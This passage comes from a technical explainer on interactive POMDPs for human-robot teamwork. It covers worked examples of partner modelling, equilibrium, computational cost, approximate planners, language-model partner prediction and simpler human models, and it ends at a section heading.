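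The two agents also react differently to a creak. The I-POMDP agent infers that the other has probably opened a door, which moves the tiger to a random side, and that the other will now listen for two turns because it no longer knows where the tiger is likely to be. After two growls from the same side, the I-POMDP agent can safely open the opposite door, even if that contradicts its initial belief. Its expected reward is still lower than that of an agent alone with the tiger. These expected rewards are calculated on the assumption that the model of the other agent is right.

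### A cook who may lead or follow

This invented example is small enough to solve by hand. A robot and a cook are about to make either stew or salad. They earn 10 if they work on the same dish and 0 otherwise. At each step the robot can commit to a dish by fetching an ingredient for it, or it can wait. Each wait reduces the reward by 1 and gives the cook a chance to go first. If the cook picks something up, the robot can see which dish it is for and join in. There is no discounting.

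The robot considers two models of the cook, with a probability of 0.5 each:

- A **leader** has already chosen a dish and will stick to it. At each step in which the robot waits, the leader picks up an ingredient with probability 0.8. If the robot commits first, it matches the leader's dish half the time.
- A **follower** is happy with either dish and picks up an ingredient unprompted with probability only 0.1. If the robot commits first, the follower tries to work out which dish it has started, and reads its move correctly 90% of the time.

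The follower starts with a belief of 0.5 in each dish. After the follower sees the robot's ingredient, the belief in the dish that ingredient suggests becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

**Committing at once.** The robot earns 10 with probability 0.9 if the cook is a follower and 0.5 if the cook is a leader:

0.5 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 7.0

**Waiting one step, then acting.** The cook picks something up with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and the robot then earns 10. Otherwise the step is silent, which is more likely with a follower. The probability that the cook is a follower rises to

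0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

Committing at that point is worth 10 × (0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.5) = 8.27. The value of the whole plan, including the cost of the wait, is

0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 8.27 − 1 = 8.05

The robot should therefore wait.

**After one silent step.** The robot has already paid for the first wait, so it compares only what lies ahead. Committing is worth 8.27. If it waits again, the cook will pick something up with probability 0.818 × 0.1 + 0.182 × 0.8 = 0.227. If the second step is silent too, the probability of a follower rises to 0.95 and committing is then worth 8.81. Waiting again is therefore worth

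0.227 × 10 + 0.773 × 8.81 − 1 = 8.08

This is less than 8.27, so the robot commits. Waiting even longer doesn't help, because the cook is now almost certainly someone who rarely moves first.

Each wait reduces the robot's reward by 1, but the first provides more useful information than the second. Ignoring that penalty, the first wait raises the robot's expected reward from 7.0 to 9.05, a gain of 2.05. The second would raise it from 8.27 to 9.08, a gain of only 0.81.

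**Treating the cook as noise.** Another robot uses a constant pickup rate of 0.45, which is correct for the first step. At that rate, the average wait is 1 / 0.45 = 2.22 steps, so the robot expects to earn 10 − 2.22 = 7.78 by waiting, compared with 7.0 by committing. It therefore waits. It doesn't change its forecast when the cook does nothing, so it keeps waiting until the cook acts.

A leader takes 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 steps on average to pick something up, which leaves 8.75. A follower takes 1 / 0.1 = 10 steps on average, which leaves 0. The robot's true average is 0.5 × 8.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.4, well below both its own estimate and the 7.0 it would have earned by committing immediately.

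A programmer could get the full 8.05 with the rule "wait once, then start", without giving the robot any model of the cook. But that rule is right only for these numbers. If 80% of cooks were followers, the robot should commit at once, and if 30% were, it should be prepared to wait twice. An agent with partner models can use its current belief to work out how long to wait.

The robot's choice of ingredient also matters, because a follower will try to infer the dish from it. Suppose that after one silent step the robot could fetch something that identified the dish, such as the salad bowl. A follower would then match it every time instead of 90% of the time, which adds 0.818 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.82 to the value of committing. The robot should make the clearer move even if it reduces the reward by up to 0.82 elsewhere. The robot that Ghose and colleagues built instead chose actions that suited many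 recipes, so that the person would reveal the dish. That works with a cook who has a dish in mind, but a follower couldn't tell from such actions which dish to make.

The robot uses the cook's silence to update how likely it thinks each model is, and its own move to update the belief inside the follower model. Before the move, it expects a follower to stand still, but afterwards it expects the follower to fetch something for the same dish. Biswas and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty about which convention a person favours from uncertainty about how the person will adapt to the robot.

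### Best response and equilibrium

The value equation gives the agent's best response to its beliefs about the partner. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, the standard equilibrium in game theory, it does not require the partner to choose a best response in return.

If the robot and the cook choose a dish at the same moment, "both make stew" is an equilibrium, and so is "both make salad". In a third equilibrium, each of them tosses a coin. If the cook tosses a coin, the robot matches half the time whatever it does, so it has no reason to stop tossing its own. The pair then earns an average of 5 instead of 10. So even if the robot knows that people play an equilibrium, it can't work out which dish to make or be sure of a good result.

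Even when an agent and its partner share a goal, the agent still has to predict what the partner will do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a central planner can treat a game with a shared payoff as one decision problem over joint actions. This gives the right value for the best outcome, but it doesn't determine which of several equally good joint actions each player will choose when they decide separately.

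*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes a game in which players have to coordinate on a colour. Nothing distinguishes yellow, blue and green, so players who haven't agreed on one beforehand can't reliably pick the same one. If the players treat those three colours alike, the best equilibrium is for both to pick red. Suppose that matching on red earned 9 points and matching on any other colour earned 10. Two players choosing at random among the other three would match a third of the time and average 3.3 points, so red would be a much better choice.

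If the robot and the cook could agree on a plan beforehand, they would do better than with any of the strategies in the leader-follower example. The rule "the robot starts, and always with stew" earns 10 with no waiting. The robot's best response earns 8.05 because the robot doesn't know what kind of cook it has met.

The argument over which approach is right predates the I-POMDP. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) worked out what follows for game theory if probabilities are a player's personal degrees of belief. On this view, a player can hold beliefs about what an opponent will do, just as they can about the weather, and choose an action based on those beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cite this work as a basis for their approach.

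Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, objected that rejecting game theory's solution concepts throws away valuable information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality. For example, if the cook knows the robot wants a matching meal, it would be strange for the robot to give much weight to models in which the cook ignores everything the robot does.

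I-POMDPs keep part of this information, because an intentional model rules out behaviour that would be irrational given the partner's beliefs. But the chain of mutual expectations stops at level 0. Harsanyi's objection is strongest when two parties know each other well enough to expect rationality from each other, and weaker when a robot meets an unfamiliar person, who may not know what it can do.

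Best response can also work poorly when the partner reasons the same way as the agent. Suppose the cook also follows the plan "wait once, then start". Both wait, then start at the same moment on dishes they chose independently. They match half the time and earn an average of 5 − 1 = 4. The robot doesn't predict this because neither of its models describes a cook who reasons as it does.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. It is difficult to find a set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. In the kitchen, adding "wait once, then start" to the robot's list of models would change the robot's best response to one that might again be missing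 from the list.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem in theory. It constructs a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and best responses to every reasonable prior over the set. The construction uses a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that lets a strategy make predictions about strategies that consult the same device, including itself. This is consistent with the self-reference limit on what an I-POMDP agent can model, because the strategies in the set aren't all ordinary programs. A computer can approximate them as closely as desired, but there is no way to tell at any point how close the approximation is.

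Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who don't know the rules of the game. These players use Thompson sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true. They too converge to an approximate equilibrium.

If their starting beliefs meet a similar condition, I-POMDP agents reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which each responds optimally to beliefs that experience doesn't contradict. Natural starting beliefs that meet this condition are hard to find. Even guaranteed convergence is of limited help in joint work, since it may take far longer than one dinner and the players may settle on a poor equilibrium.

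A designer who programs both parties, or can train the person in a fixed routine, can pick a good joint plan. Otherwise the agent has to choose a best response to the person, and the result depends on how well its partner models fit them.

### What holds at any finite level

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that three useful properties of POMDPs carry over to I-POMDPs with a finite number of levels.

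The agent's belief is still a sufficient statistic. In the leader-follower example, the robot needs only the current probability that the cook is a follower, not the number of silent steps that led to it.

The second property is that, for any fixed number of remaining steps, the value function is piecewise linear and convex. "Piecewise linear" means that its graph consists of straight segments, each corresponding to a plan. The leader-follower example has only two partner models, so each plan is fully described by what it earns with each of them:

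| Plan | With a leader | With a follower | At even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit at once | 5.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Wait once, then commit | 8.0 | 8.1 | 8.05 |
| Wait up to twice, then commit | 8.6 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

If *f* is the probability that the cook is a follower, committing at once is worth 5 + 4f and waiting once is worth 8 + 0.1f. These lines cross at f = 0.77, and above that point the robot should commit at once. The lines for waiting once and waiting twice cross at 0.43, and below that point the robot should be prepared to wait at least twice. The robot can store a short list of plans and choose the one with the highest value at its current belief, instead of solving the problem separately for every value of *f*. Solvers for larger problems do the same, but they represent each plan's value with a longer list of numbers, called an alpha vector, which has one entry for each interactive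 state.

"Convex" means that the graph never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points, so free information can't lower the agent's expected reward. If the robot knew from the start which kind of cook it had, it would commit at once with a follower and earn 9.0, or wait for a leader to move and earn 8.75. The average is 8.875, compared with 8.05 without the information. Asking the cook, "Do you already have something in mind?" would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the reward by less than about 0.8 and the cook answered truthfully without naming the dish.

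The third property concerns problems with no fixed end. An agent can solve these by value iteration: it starts with any estimate of the value function, puts it into the right-hand side of the value equation to get a better one, and repeats. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that this always converges to the same answer, whatever the starting estimate. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so the number of passes needed to bring the error below ε is at most

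N = log( R_max / (ε(1 − γ)) ) / log(1/γ), rounded up

where R_max is the largest possible reward. With a maximum reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, 149 passes are enough to bring the error below 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, 66 are enough. The proof requires γ to be less than 1, so it doesn't cover the undiscounted leader-follower example, which is simple enough to solve directly.

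The formula doesn't contain the nesting level, so a level-3 agent needs no more passes than a level-1 agent with the same rewards and discount factor. Each pass takes more work, though, because the agent has to predict its partner's actions by solving the partner models at every level below its own.

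## What it costs to compute

The robot in the leader-follower example could make its choice with a few lines of arithmetic because it had only two partner models, both with known probabilities of acting, and never needed to look far ahead. In larger problems, the agent's belief covers more possibilities, each further planning step multiplies the number of futures to compare, and each nesting level adds partner models that the agent has to solve.

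### How the work grows

A belief over 200 kitchen states and 30 partner models has 6,000 entries. If the models are intentional, the number of entries grows as the agent looks further ahead, because each action the partner might take and each observation it might make could change the partner's belief. In *Interactive POMDP Lite*, Hoang and Low give figures for a game with ten physical states, where each player has three actions and eight possible observations. A player using an I-POMDP had to consider 66,110 interactive states to plan two steps ahead and 1,587,010 to plan three. The extra step multiplied the number by about 24 because there are 24 combinations of an action and an observation.

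The agent's own future branches in the same way. In the two-agent tiger game, an agent has three actions and six possible observations: a growl from the left or right, combined with a creak on the left, a creak on the right or silence. It could hold any of 18 beliefs after one step, 324 after two and 104,976 after four. With the same method, a computer 1,000 times as fast could look only two or three steps further ahead.

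Researchers call these two problems the curse of dimensionality and the curse of history. Ordinary POMDPs have both, and nesting makes both worse. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate the cost of nesting by assuming that the agent considers at most M models at each level. A level-0 model is a POMDP, so it takes one solution. A level-1 robot solves M such models to find out what each possible cook would do. With those predictions filled in, its own problem is one more POMDP, which makes M + 1. A level-2 robot has M models of a level-1 cook, each of which takes M + 1 solutions, and again its own problem adds one:

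M(M + 1) + 1 = M² + M + 1

At level *l*, the robot solves 1 + M + M² + … + Mˡ POMDPs. This is on the order of Mˡ because the last term dominates. With M = 10, that is 11 POMDPs at level 1, 111 at level 2 and 1,111 at level 3.

This count assumes that each model has its own set of models beneath it. If all ten level-1 cooks considered the same ten level-0 robots, and the robot could store a full policy for each, it would solve 21 POMDPs at level 2 instead of 111.

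### Hard in the worst case

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi conclude that solving an I-POMDP, like solving a POMDP, is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon and undecidable for an infinite one. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class, and no known method solves all its instances quickly. If a problem is undecidable, no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

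Both results are about the hardest cases, so they don't set a minimum time for any particular small task. The leader-follower problem is easy, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi worked out the tiger game three steps ahead. But a problem with few states can still be hard. In Hoang and Low's ten-state game, the I-POMDP player ran out of memory when planning three steps ahead.

No program can decide in every case whether some policy reaches an exact target. This is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds, because an agent that discounts future rewards can stop after a known number of passes and still be within any chosen error of the best value.

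Planning centrally for a whole team is harder still. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz note that the standard model for this, the decentralized POMDP, is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time. An I-POMDP agent avoids some of this work because a designer has already given it a list of partner models.

### The interactive particle filter

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz use sampling to reduce the computation needed for the belief update. A particle filter replaces a full probability distribution with a collection of guesses, or particles. If 850 out of 1,000 particles have the tiger on the left, the agent is 85% sure that it is there. In their interactive version, each particle is an interactive state, so it contains a guess about the world and a guess about the partner's model.

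The tiger game shows how this works with two particles. The first agent has listened and heard a growl from the left but no creak.

1. **Sample interactive states.** One particle puts the tiger on the left and the other puts it on the right. In both, the second agent thinks that each side is equally likely.
2. **Solve each partner model.** The filter solves the second agent's POMDP for that belief and finds that its best action is to listen.
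3. **Propagate.** Nobody has opened a door, so the tiger stays where it is in both particles.
4. **Imagine the partner's observations.** The second agent may have heard a growl from either side, so each particle splits into two. In one copy the second agent is now 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and in the other it is 15% sure.
5. **Weight.** The filter multiplies the chance of the second agent's imagined growl by the chance of what the first agent really heard. If the tiger is on the left and the second agent heard it there, the weight is 0.85 × 0.765 = 0.65. The other three weights are 0.115, 0.115 and 0.02. After rescaling, they match the exact update.
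6. **Resample.** The filter draws two new particles at random, in proportion to the weights.

Without resampling, the last step, the number of particles would double every time, but resampling introduces error. With two particles, there is a 72% chance that both new ones put the tiger on the left, and the agent would then be certain of something it should believe with 85% confidence. As the number of particles grows, the error shrinks and the filter's belief converges to the exact one.

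At level 2, the second agent's belief is also a set of particles, so the fourth step runs another particle filter inside each particle. With 500 particles at each level, there are 250,000 models at the bottom level.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz tested the filter on three problems. Besides the tiger game, they used a cooperative one in which two agents operate and repair a machine whose parts may fail. In the third, a drone searches nine sectors for a person who may move to avoid it. These are their times for a single belief update:

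| Problem | Physical states | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 0.15 seconds | 2 min 23 s |
| Machine | 3 | 0.45 seconds | 1 min 38 s |
| Drone | 36 | 2.9 seconds | 2 min 56 s, with 100 particles |

All the other entries are for 500 particles. The tiger and machine problems ran on a 1.7 GHz Pentium IV with 512 MB of memory, and the drone problem on a 3.0 GHz Xeon with 2 GB. How the times grow matters more now than the times themselves. Increasing the particles from 500 to 1,000 in the tiger problem roughly doubled the level-1 time, to 0.33 seconds. The level-2 time rose almost fivefold, to 11 minutes 41 seconds, because the number of models grows with the square of the number of particles.

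Making a plan requires many belief updates. At level 1, planning the tiger game took 1.4 seconds for two steps, 1 minute 44 seconds for three and 19 minutes for four, on a slightly faster Pentium. The program ran out of memory at five steps. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz then had the agent plan for only a sample of the observations it might receive. This cut the time for four steps to under 3 minutes and allowed a seven-step plan in 12 minutes. Sampling helped less in the drone problem, which has only three observations to sample from, and a four-step plan there took 121 minutes. These plans are all much shorter than a recipe in the kitchen of Ghose and colleagues, which takes 18.7 steps on average.

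The approximation has only a loose error guarantee at level 1. For three steps of the tiger game with 1,000 particles, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz observed a worst shortfall in reward of 2.8, while the guarantee allowed up to 77.6. They found no useful guarantee for level 2 and above, because a small error in the partner's belief can completely change the predicted action.

### Fewer models and smaller policies

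An agent needs a partner model mainly to predict actions, so it can merge models that always predict the same ones. Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) use this idea in *Exact Solutions of Interactive POMDPs Using Behavioral Equivalence*. With one step left in the tiger game, the second agent opens the left door if it believes the chance that the tiger is there is below 10%, opens the right door if that chance is above 90%, and listens otherwise, so its infinitely many possible beliefs reduce to three groups.

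Merging equivalent models of the partner doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the agent's reward depends only on the physical state and the actions. If a robot is rewarded for keeping a cook informed, it can't merge the model of a cook who knows the pan is hot with the model of one who doesn't, even if both cooks would act the same way. The agent also has to solve the models before it can tell which are equivalent, and longer planning horizons usually produce more groups of equivalent models.

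A designer can avoid solving partner models altogether by describing the partner as a finite-state controller. If the controller has five internal states and the kitchen has 200, the whole problem becomes an ordinary POMDP with 1,000 states, which existing software can handle. The drawback is that the modeled cook keeps going to the fridge even after seeing someone move the stock, unless the designer has included a rule for that.

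Sonu and Doshi, in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*, instead limit the size of the agent's own policy, which they also represent as a controller. Ordinary policy iteration enlarges the controller with each round of improvement, which slows the next round. Their bounded version improves the controller while keeping its size fixed. A controller that is too small can't represent the best policy, so the agent may get less reward.

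In *Bimodal Switching for Online Planning in Multiagent Settings*, the same two researchers have the agent plan at first as if it were alone, and take its partner into account later. They designed this for problems in which the agent can't see its partner's actions and has to infer them from changes in the world. An agent that hardly knows the state of the world can't learn much about its partner from such changes. The method would be a poor fit for the leader-follower kitchen, because the robot there can see the cook and learns the most from the first silent step.

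Some other systems save computation by tracking a person's beliefs without solving for a plan. Others, such as the players trained by Biswas and colleagues, save it by using nested training instead of explicit beliefs.

### A partner who sees everything

I-POMDP Lite keeps the agent's uncertainty about the world but assumes the partner has none. It starts with a partner who acts at random, finds the best reply to that partner in each state, and works upwards one level at a time. The partner's predicted action depends only on the physical state, so the program can solve each level once and store the result. The computation needed for prediction grows linearly with the number of levels rather than exponentially.

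Hoang and Low compared the two approaches in a competitive game with the ten states described above. The I-POMDP player used an approximate solver and modeled its opponent as having imperfect senses.

| Player | Reward against an opponent with imperfect senses | Reward against an opponent who sees everything | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP, 2 steps ahead | 13.3 | −37.9 | 177 seconds |
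| I-POMDP Lite, 10 steps ahead | 17.4 | 24.7 | 24 seconds |

The simpler model did better even against the kind of opponent the I-POMDP player expected. Its longer horizon probably helped, but even with a one-step horizon it scored 15.2, about the same as the I-POMDP player given the margins of error. The loss of 37.9 shows the danger of a wrong partner model more than a flaw in the framework, because an I-POMDP can model a partner with perfect senses, but this one did not.

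Hoang and Low also modelled a road junction with more than 18,000 states, in which an autonomous car meets a car with a human driver. Over 800 crossings, predicting the driver's actions led to lower penalties for delays and accidents than treating them as noise. A script stood in for the human driver, and both cars could observe the full state of the junction.

A wrong prediction provably reduces the agent's total reward by at most a constant times the largest error in the predicted probabilities. For the ten-state game, that constant is about 55,000 times the largest single reward, while a player who earned that reward at every step would collect only 20 times as much in total. The bound is therefore informative only if the predicted probabilities are accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

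For joint work, the main drawback of I-POMDP Lite is that it can't represent a partner's false beliefs, such as a cook's belief that the water is already salted when it isn't. It also uses fixed probabilities for the partner's level, so the agent doesn't learn during the meal how far ahead the cook is thinking.

### Searching only the likely futures

Monte Carlo tree search reduces computation by simulating some possible futures instead of comparing them all. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) describes POMCP, a standard planner that uses this method. Each simulation draws a possible state from the agent's belief and plays the problem forward from there. The planner favours actions that have done well but also tries those it has rarely tested. It records the average result of each action after each history of actions and observations. The agent can stop the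 search at any time and take the best action found so far. For continuous quantities, such as the position of a robot's arm, planners usually add new branches gradually rather than cover every value.

*Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems* (Schwartz, 2023) describes a nested version that Schwartz developed with Zhou and Kurniawati in 2022. It keeps one search tree for each nesting level. Simulations in the robot's tree use the tree one level below to predict the cook's moves, and that tree uses the one below it to predict the robot's. The search concentrates on the parts of the cook's model that matter for the robot's current belief. It produced substantially better policies than I-POMDP Lite and was, in the best case, more than 50 times faster, without assuming that the partner sees everything. It does assume that the partner reasons at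 one specific level. Like any search by sampling, it may also miss a rare but important event, such as the cook reaching across a hot pan.

An agent can handle larger problems if it doesn't have to solve partner models while it is acting. The planner in *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) starts with a set of complete policies and assumes its partner follows one of them. It updates the probability of each policy as it observes the partner, and uses the same policies to guide its search. In the limit, the method converges to the optimal solution for that set of policies, but this result doesn't apply if the partner follows none of them.

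| Planner | Size of problem | What it assumes about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive particle filter | 36 states; 4 steps in 121 minutes | level 0, with known goals and senses |
| I-POMDP Lite | 100 states; 100 steps in about 6.5 hours | sees the whole state |
| Nested tree search | over 88,000 states | reasons at one specific level |
| Search with ready-made policies | up to 10¹⁴ states and 10⁸ observations | follows one of a known set of policies |

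The number of states is a poor measure of progress here. A sampling planner never has to list all the states, so having 10¹⁴ of them may add little computation if most rarely occur. The last planner also receives its partner policies as input, whereas the others have to compute the partner's behaviour.

### Pretending that the uncertainty will end

Another shortcut, QMDP, lets an agent choose as if it will know everything after its next action. The agent works out how good each action would be in each possible case, then averages those values using its current belief. This takes much less computation than planning for every belief it might hold later, but it gives the agent no reason to act just to gather information.

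In the leader-follower example, knowing which kind of cook it had would raise the robot's expected reward to 8.875. Suppose the robot can ask, "Do you already have something in mind?", which reduces its reward by 0.2, or open and close its gripper, which reduces it by 0.1, and the cook does nothing in the meantime. Asking is worth 8.875 − 0.2 = 8.675, more than any plan without the question. But QMDP assumes that the robot will also know the answer after moving its gripper, so it values that action at 8.775. The robot therefore moves its gripper, learns nothing, and makes the same choice again.

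Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, use QMDP to keep a nested model computable. Every agent in their framework can see the physical state but doesn't know how many levels its partner reasons through. Level 0 acts at random or by a simple rule, and each higher level chooses its best response to the levels below. The number of levels follows a Poisson distribution, which is described by a single number, its average. If the agent's starting estimate of that average is a/b, then after *m* rounds it becomes

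(a + sum of the levels observed) / (b + m)

With a = 3 and b = 2, the agent initially estimates its partner's level as 1.5. If it then sees its partner play at levels 1, 2 and 2, the estimate becomes (3 + 5) / (2 + 3) = 1.6. The update takes very little computation, but the agent must recognise the level behind each round of play, which is difficult if a partner would act the same way at several levels. An agent that believes it is at level K has to solve about K MDPs each time its belief changes. Zhu and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

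Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2019) built the same shortcut into a neural network in *IPOMDP-net*. The network contains a nested belief update and a QMDP planner. It learns its transition, observation and reward functions in advance by trial and error, so nobody has to write them by hand, and once trained it can plan in environments it hasn't seen. However, like QMDP, it doesn't account for the value of gathering information, and the learned functions aren't guaranteed to be correct in a new kitchen.

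### Language models as partner predictors

Most of these methods still have to compute what the partner would do. By 2024, researchers were also using language models to predict this. A model trained on many descriptions of people cooking can estimate how likely someone who wants stew is to open the fridge, without solving the cook's planning problem.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, combine such estimates with Bayes' rule. Their system infers a simulated person's goals and beliefs from how the person looks for objects in a flat. For each candidate goal and belief, a language model estimates the probability of each action, and the system multiplies these estimates together over time.

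The researchers trained a small language model on the task and used it to steer a much larger one, which they did not train:

P(action) ∝ large model × trained small model / untrained small model

Suppose the large model gives the fridge and the cupboard 50% each, and training has raised the small model's estimate for the fridge from 30% to 60%. The combined estimate for the fridge is then about 78%. This transfers what the small model has learned without the compute needed to train the large one.

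The system answered 81.3% of questions about the person's goals and beliefs correctly, compared with 93.0% for human participants. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, the largest language model tested, reached 69.4% without the extra guidance. The questions were about recordings, so the experiment tests how well a system infers hidden goals and beliefs, but not how well it chooses joint actions.

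With the language model, the agent no longer has to solve the partner's planning problem, but it still has to compare just as many futures if it plans with the language model's predictions. More computation is also no longer guaranteed to bring the agent's belief closer to the exact answer. Zhang and colleagues include the language model's error in their equations as an unknown term. Because of this error, a particle filter using the same estimates would converge to the wrong belief.

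Small errors can also accumulate. The recordings average about 36 actions each. If the model overestimated the probability of every action under one goal by 10% compared with another, the odds between the two goals would be wrong by a factor of 1.1³⁶, or about 31, after 36 actions. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, but they would accumulate if the model were consistently wrong about how people search a kitchen.

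A language model can also do its work in advance. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to write two sets of if-then rules for Overcooked, a video game in which two players make and deliver soup. One set predicts what the partner will do next, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. The program tests the rules with a partner, and the language model then revises the ones that caused trouble. During the final game, the agent follows the rules without consulting the language model. Compared with the average of two agents that consult a language model as they play, this method made 77.7% fewer queries and cut the delay before each action by 97.1%.

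This approach leaves almost no planning to do during the game, but it keeps less of the I-POMDP than the Bayesian system does. Its rules predict a single behaviour without a probability, so an agent that predicts "the cook will deliver the soup" can't calculate whether a 20% chance of being wrong makes it worth waiting.

The predictions were still useful. The team tested the rules with other AI players in five kitchens, with the agent in each of two roles. Rules written without any partner prediction got lower rewards in all ten combinations. In the smallest kitchen, the reward in one role fell from 182 to 168. But using the prediction during play didn't always help. In six of the ten, the agent did better when the language model considered the partner while writing the rules but the finished action rules didn't use the prediction. With human partners, the full version had the highest average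 reward in all five kitchens, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that explicit predictions may be less reliable when a partner's actions are hard to interpret, as those of some AI players are.

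## Simpler models of a human partner

When a full I-POMDP takes too much computation, a designer can simplify it by leaving out part of what it represents about the partner. This limits which of the partner's behaviours the robot can anticipate.

*Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a repair job that shows what is lost with each simplification. A robot and a person move around a four-by-three grid. The devices in the two top corners are broken, and a third device needs routine maintenance, which the robot can do alone. To fix a broken device, the person has to fetch a component from a toolbox, and then both have to perform the repair on the same square at the same time. The person prefers to start with one of the broken devices, but the robot doesn't know which. The robot can see where the person is but not whether they are carrying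 a component. In the model, the person sees only their own square, so they don't know where the robot is unless it is on the same square.

### What each alternative assumes

**A POMDP with a known human policy** treats the person as part of the environment and assumes they act by one fixed rule. The rule can depend on what the robot does. For instance, the person might walk over to a device if the robot is waiting there.

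**A hidden-type model** adds a few unknown facts about the person, such as their preferred device, their skill or their willingness to accept advice. It has a rule for how the person acts under each combination of these facts, and the robot works out which combination fits. This is still an ordinary POMDP, because the unknown facts become part of the hidden state.

**A decentralised POMDP** (Dec-POMDP) produces a plan for the whole team before work starts. Each member gets a policy that depends only on what that member observes, and everyone shares the same reward. The robot and the person can therefore arrive at a device together even if they can't see each other on the way. But the robot's half of the plan is only good if the person follows the other half. In tests by You and colleagues, the robot followed its half of a joint plan for the repair job and had a 0% success rate with simulated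 people who had not been given their half.

**An assistance game**, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, has two players with the same reward function, but only the human knows the goal that determines the reward, so the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. You et al. describe this as a special case of a Dec-POMDP in which the human sees everything and the robot sees everything except the goal. A full solution is again a pair of policies, and the human's policy may include actions chosen partly to inform the robot. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes how both players could learn such policies over repeated interactions, with the human rarely changing policy and the robot doing most of the adapting.

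The term "assistance game" doesn't specify how much the modelled person thinks about the robot. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) starts from a result by Shah and colleagues that once the designer fixes the human's policy, finding the robot's best response is an ordinary POMDP. The assistance game is then a hidden-type model in which the hidden type is the human's goal.

| Model | What it assumes about the person | What it can express in the repair job | What it can't express |
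|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP with a known policy | follows one known rule | people forget the component one time in ten | this person, unlike most, starts on the right |
| Hidden-type model | follows a known rule for their type, which is unknown | this person seems to prefer the right-hand device | this person has a new opinion of the robot, unless the designer adds a variable for it |
| Dec-POMDP | follows their half of a joint plan | both arrive together without seeing each other | this person has never heard of the plan |
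| Assistance game | knows the shared goal and plays their part in the best pair of policies | this person steps left early to show the robot where to go | this person misjudges what the robot has inferred |
| I-POMDP | acts on their own beliefs, which may concern the robot | this person waits because they think the robot hasn't noticed their preference | this person reasons at the robot's own level or above |

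### Updating a hidden type

If *z* stands for the hidden facts about the person, the robot's new belief is

b′(s′, z′) = β · O(s′, a, o) · Σ b(s, z) · Σ P(aⱼ | s, z) · T(s, a, s′) · P(z′ | z, a)

The first sum is over earlier states and types, and the second is over the actions the person may have taken. The last factor describes how the type changes from one step to the next. For a fixed preference, it is 1 if the type stays the same and 0 otherwise. Unlike the I-POMDP update, this formula doesn't include the person's possible observations or their own belief update.

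In the repair job, as in the kitchen, only some actions help the robot tell the types apart. A step up from the toolbox brings the person closer to both broken devices, but a step to the left suggests that they want to start with the left one.

A robot can estimate a person's willingness to accept advice by counting how often they accept it, as in fictitious play. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) treat the probability that a person goes along with the robot as unknown and represent the robot's uncertainty about it with beta distributions, which are easy to update.

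A robot that estimates one hidden fact about its partner and takes the others for granted can misinterpret what the partner does. Suppose a robot helping with the shopping starts at even odds on whether the list includes a bottle of cleaning fluid. A person who needs the bottle and can pick it up has a 40% chance of doing so on each turn. If the robot assumes the person can pick it up, then after three turns without the bottle, its belief that the bottle is on the list falls to 0.216 / 1.216 = 18%. If there is also a 50% chance that the person can't pick it up, the correct figure is 38%, because the person may need the bottle but be unable to get it.

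A hidden-type model is enough when the unknown facts, such as a weak grip or a preference for the left-hand device, stay the same or change in a way that doesn't depend on the person's view of the robot. The model can also account for some limits on what the person knows. In *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025), the hidden variable is the subtask the person intends to do next. The planner allows for the person's limited field of view, and the robot can influence which subtask they choose by taking actions that update what they know.

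### The case for stopping there

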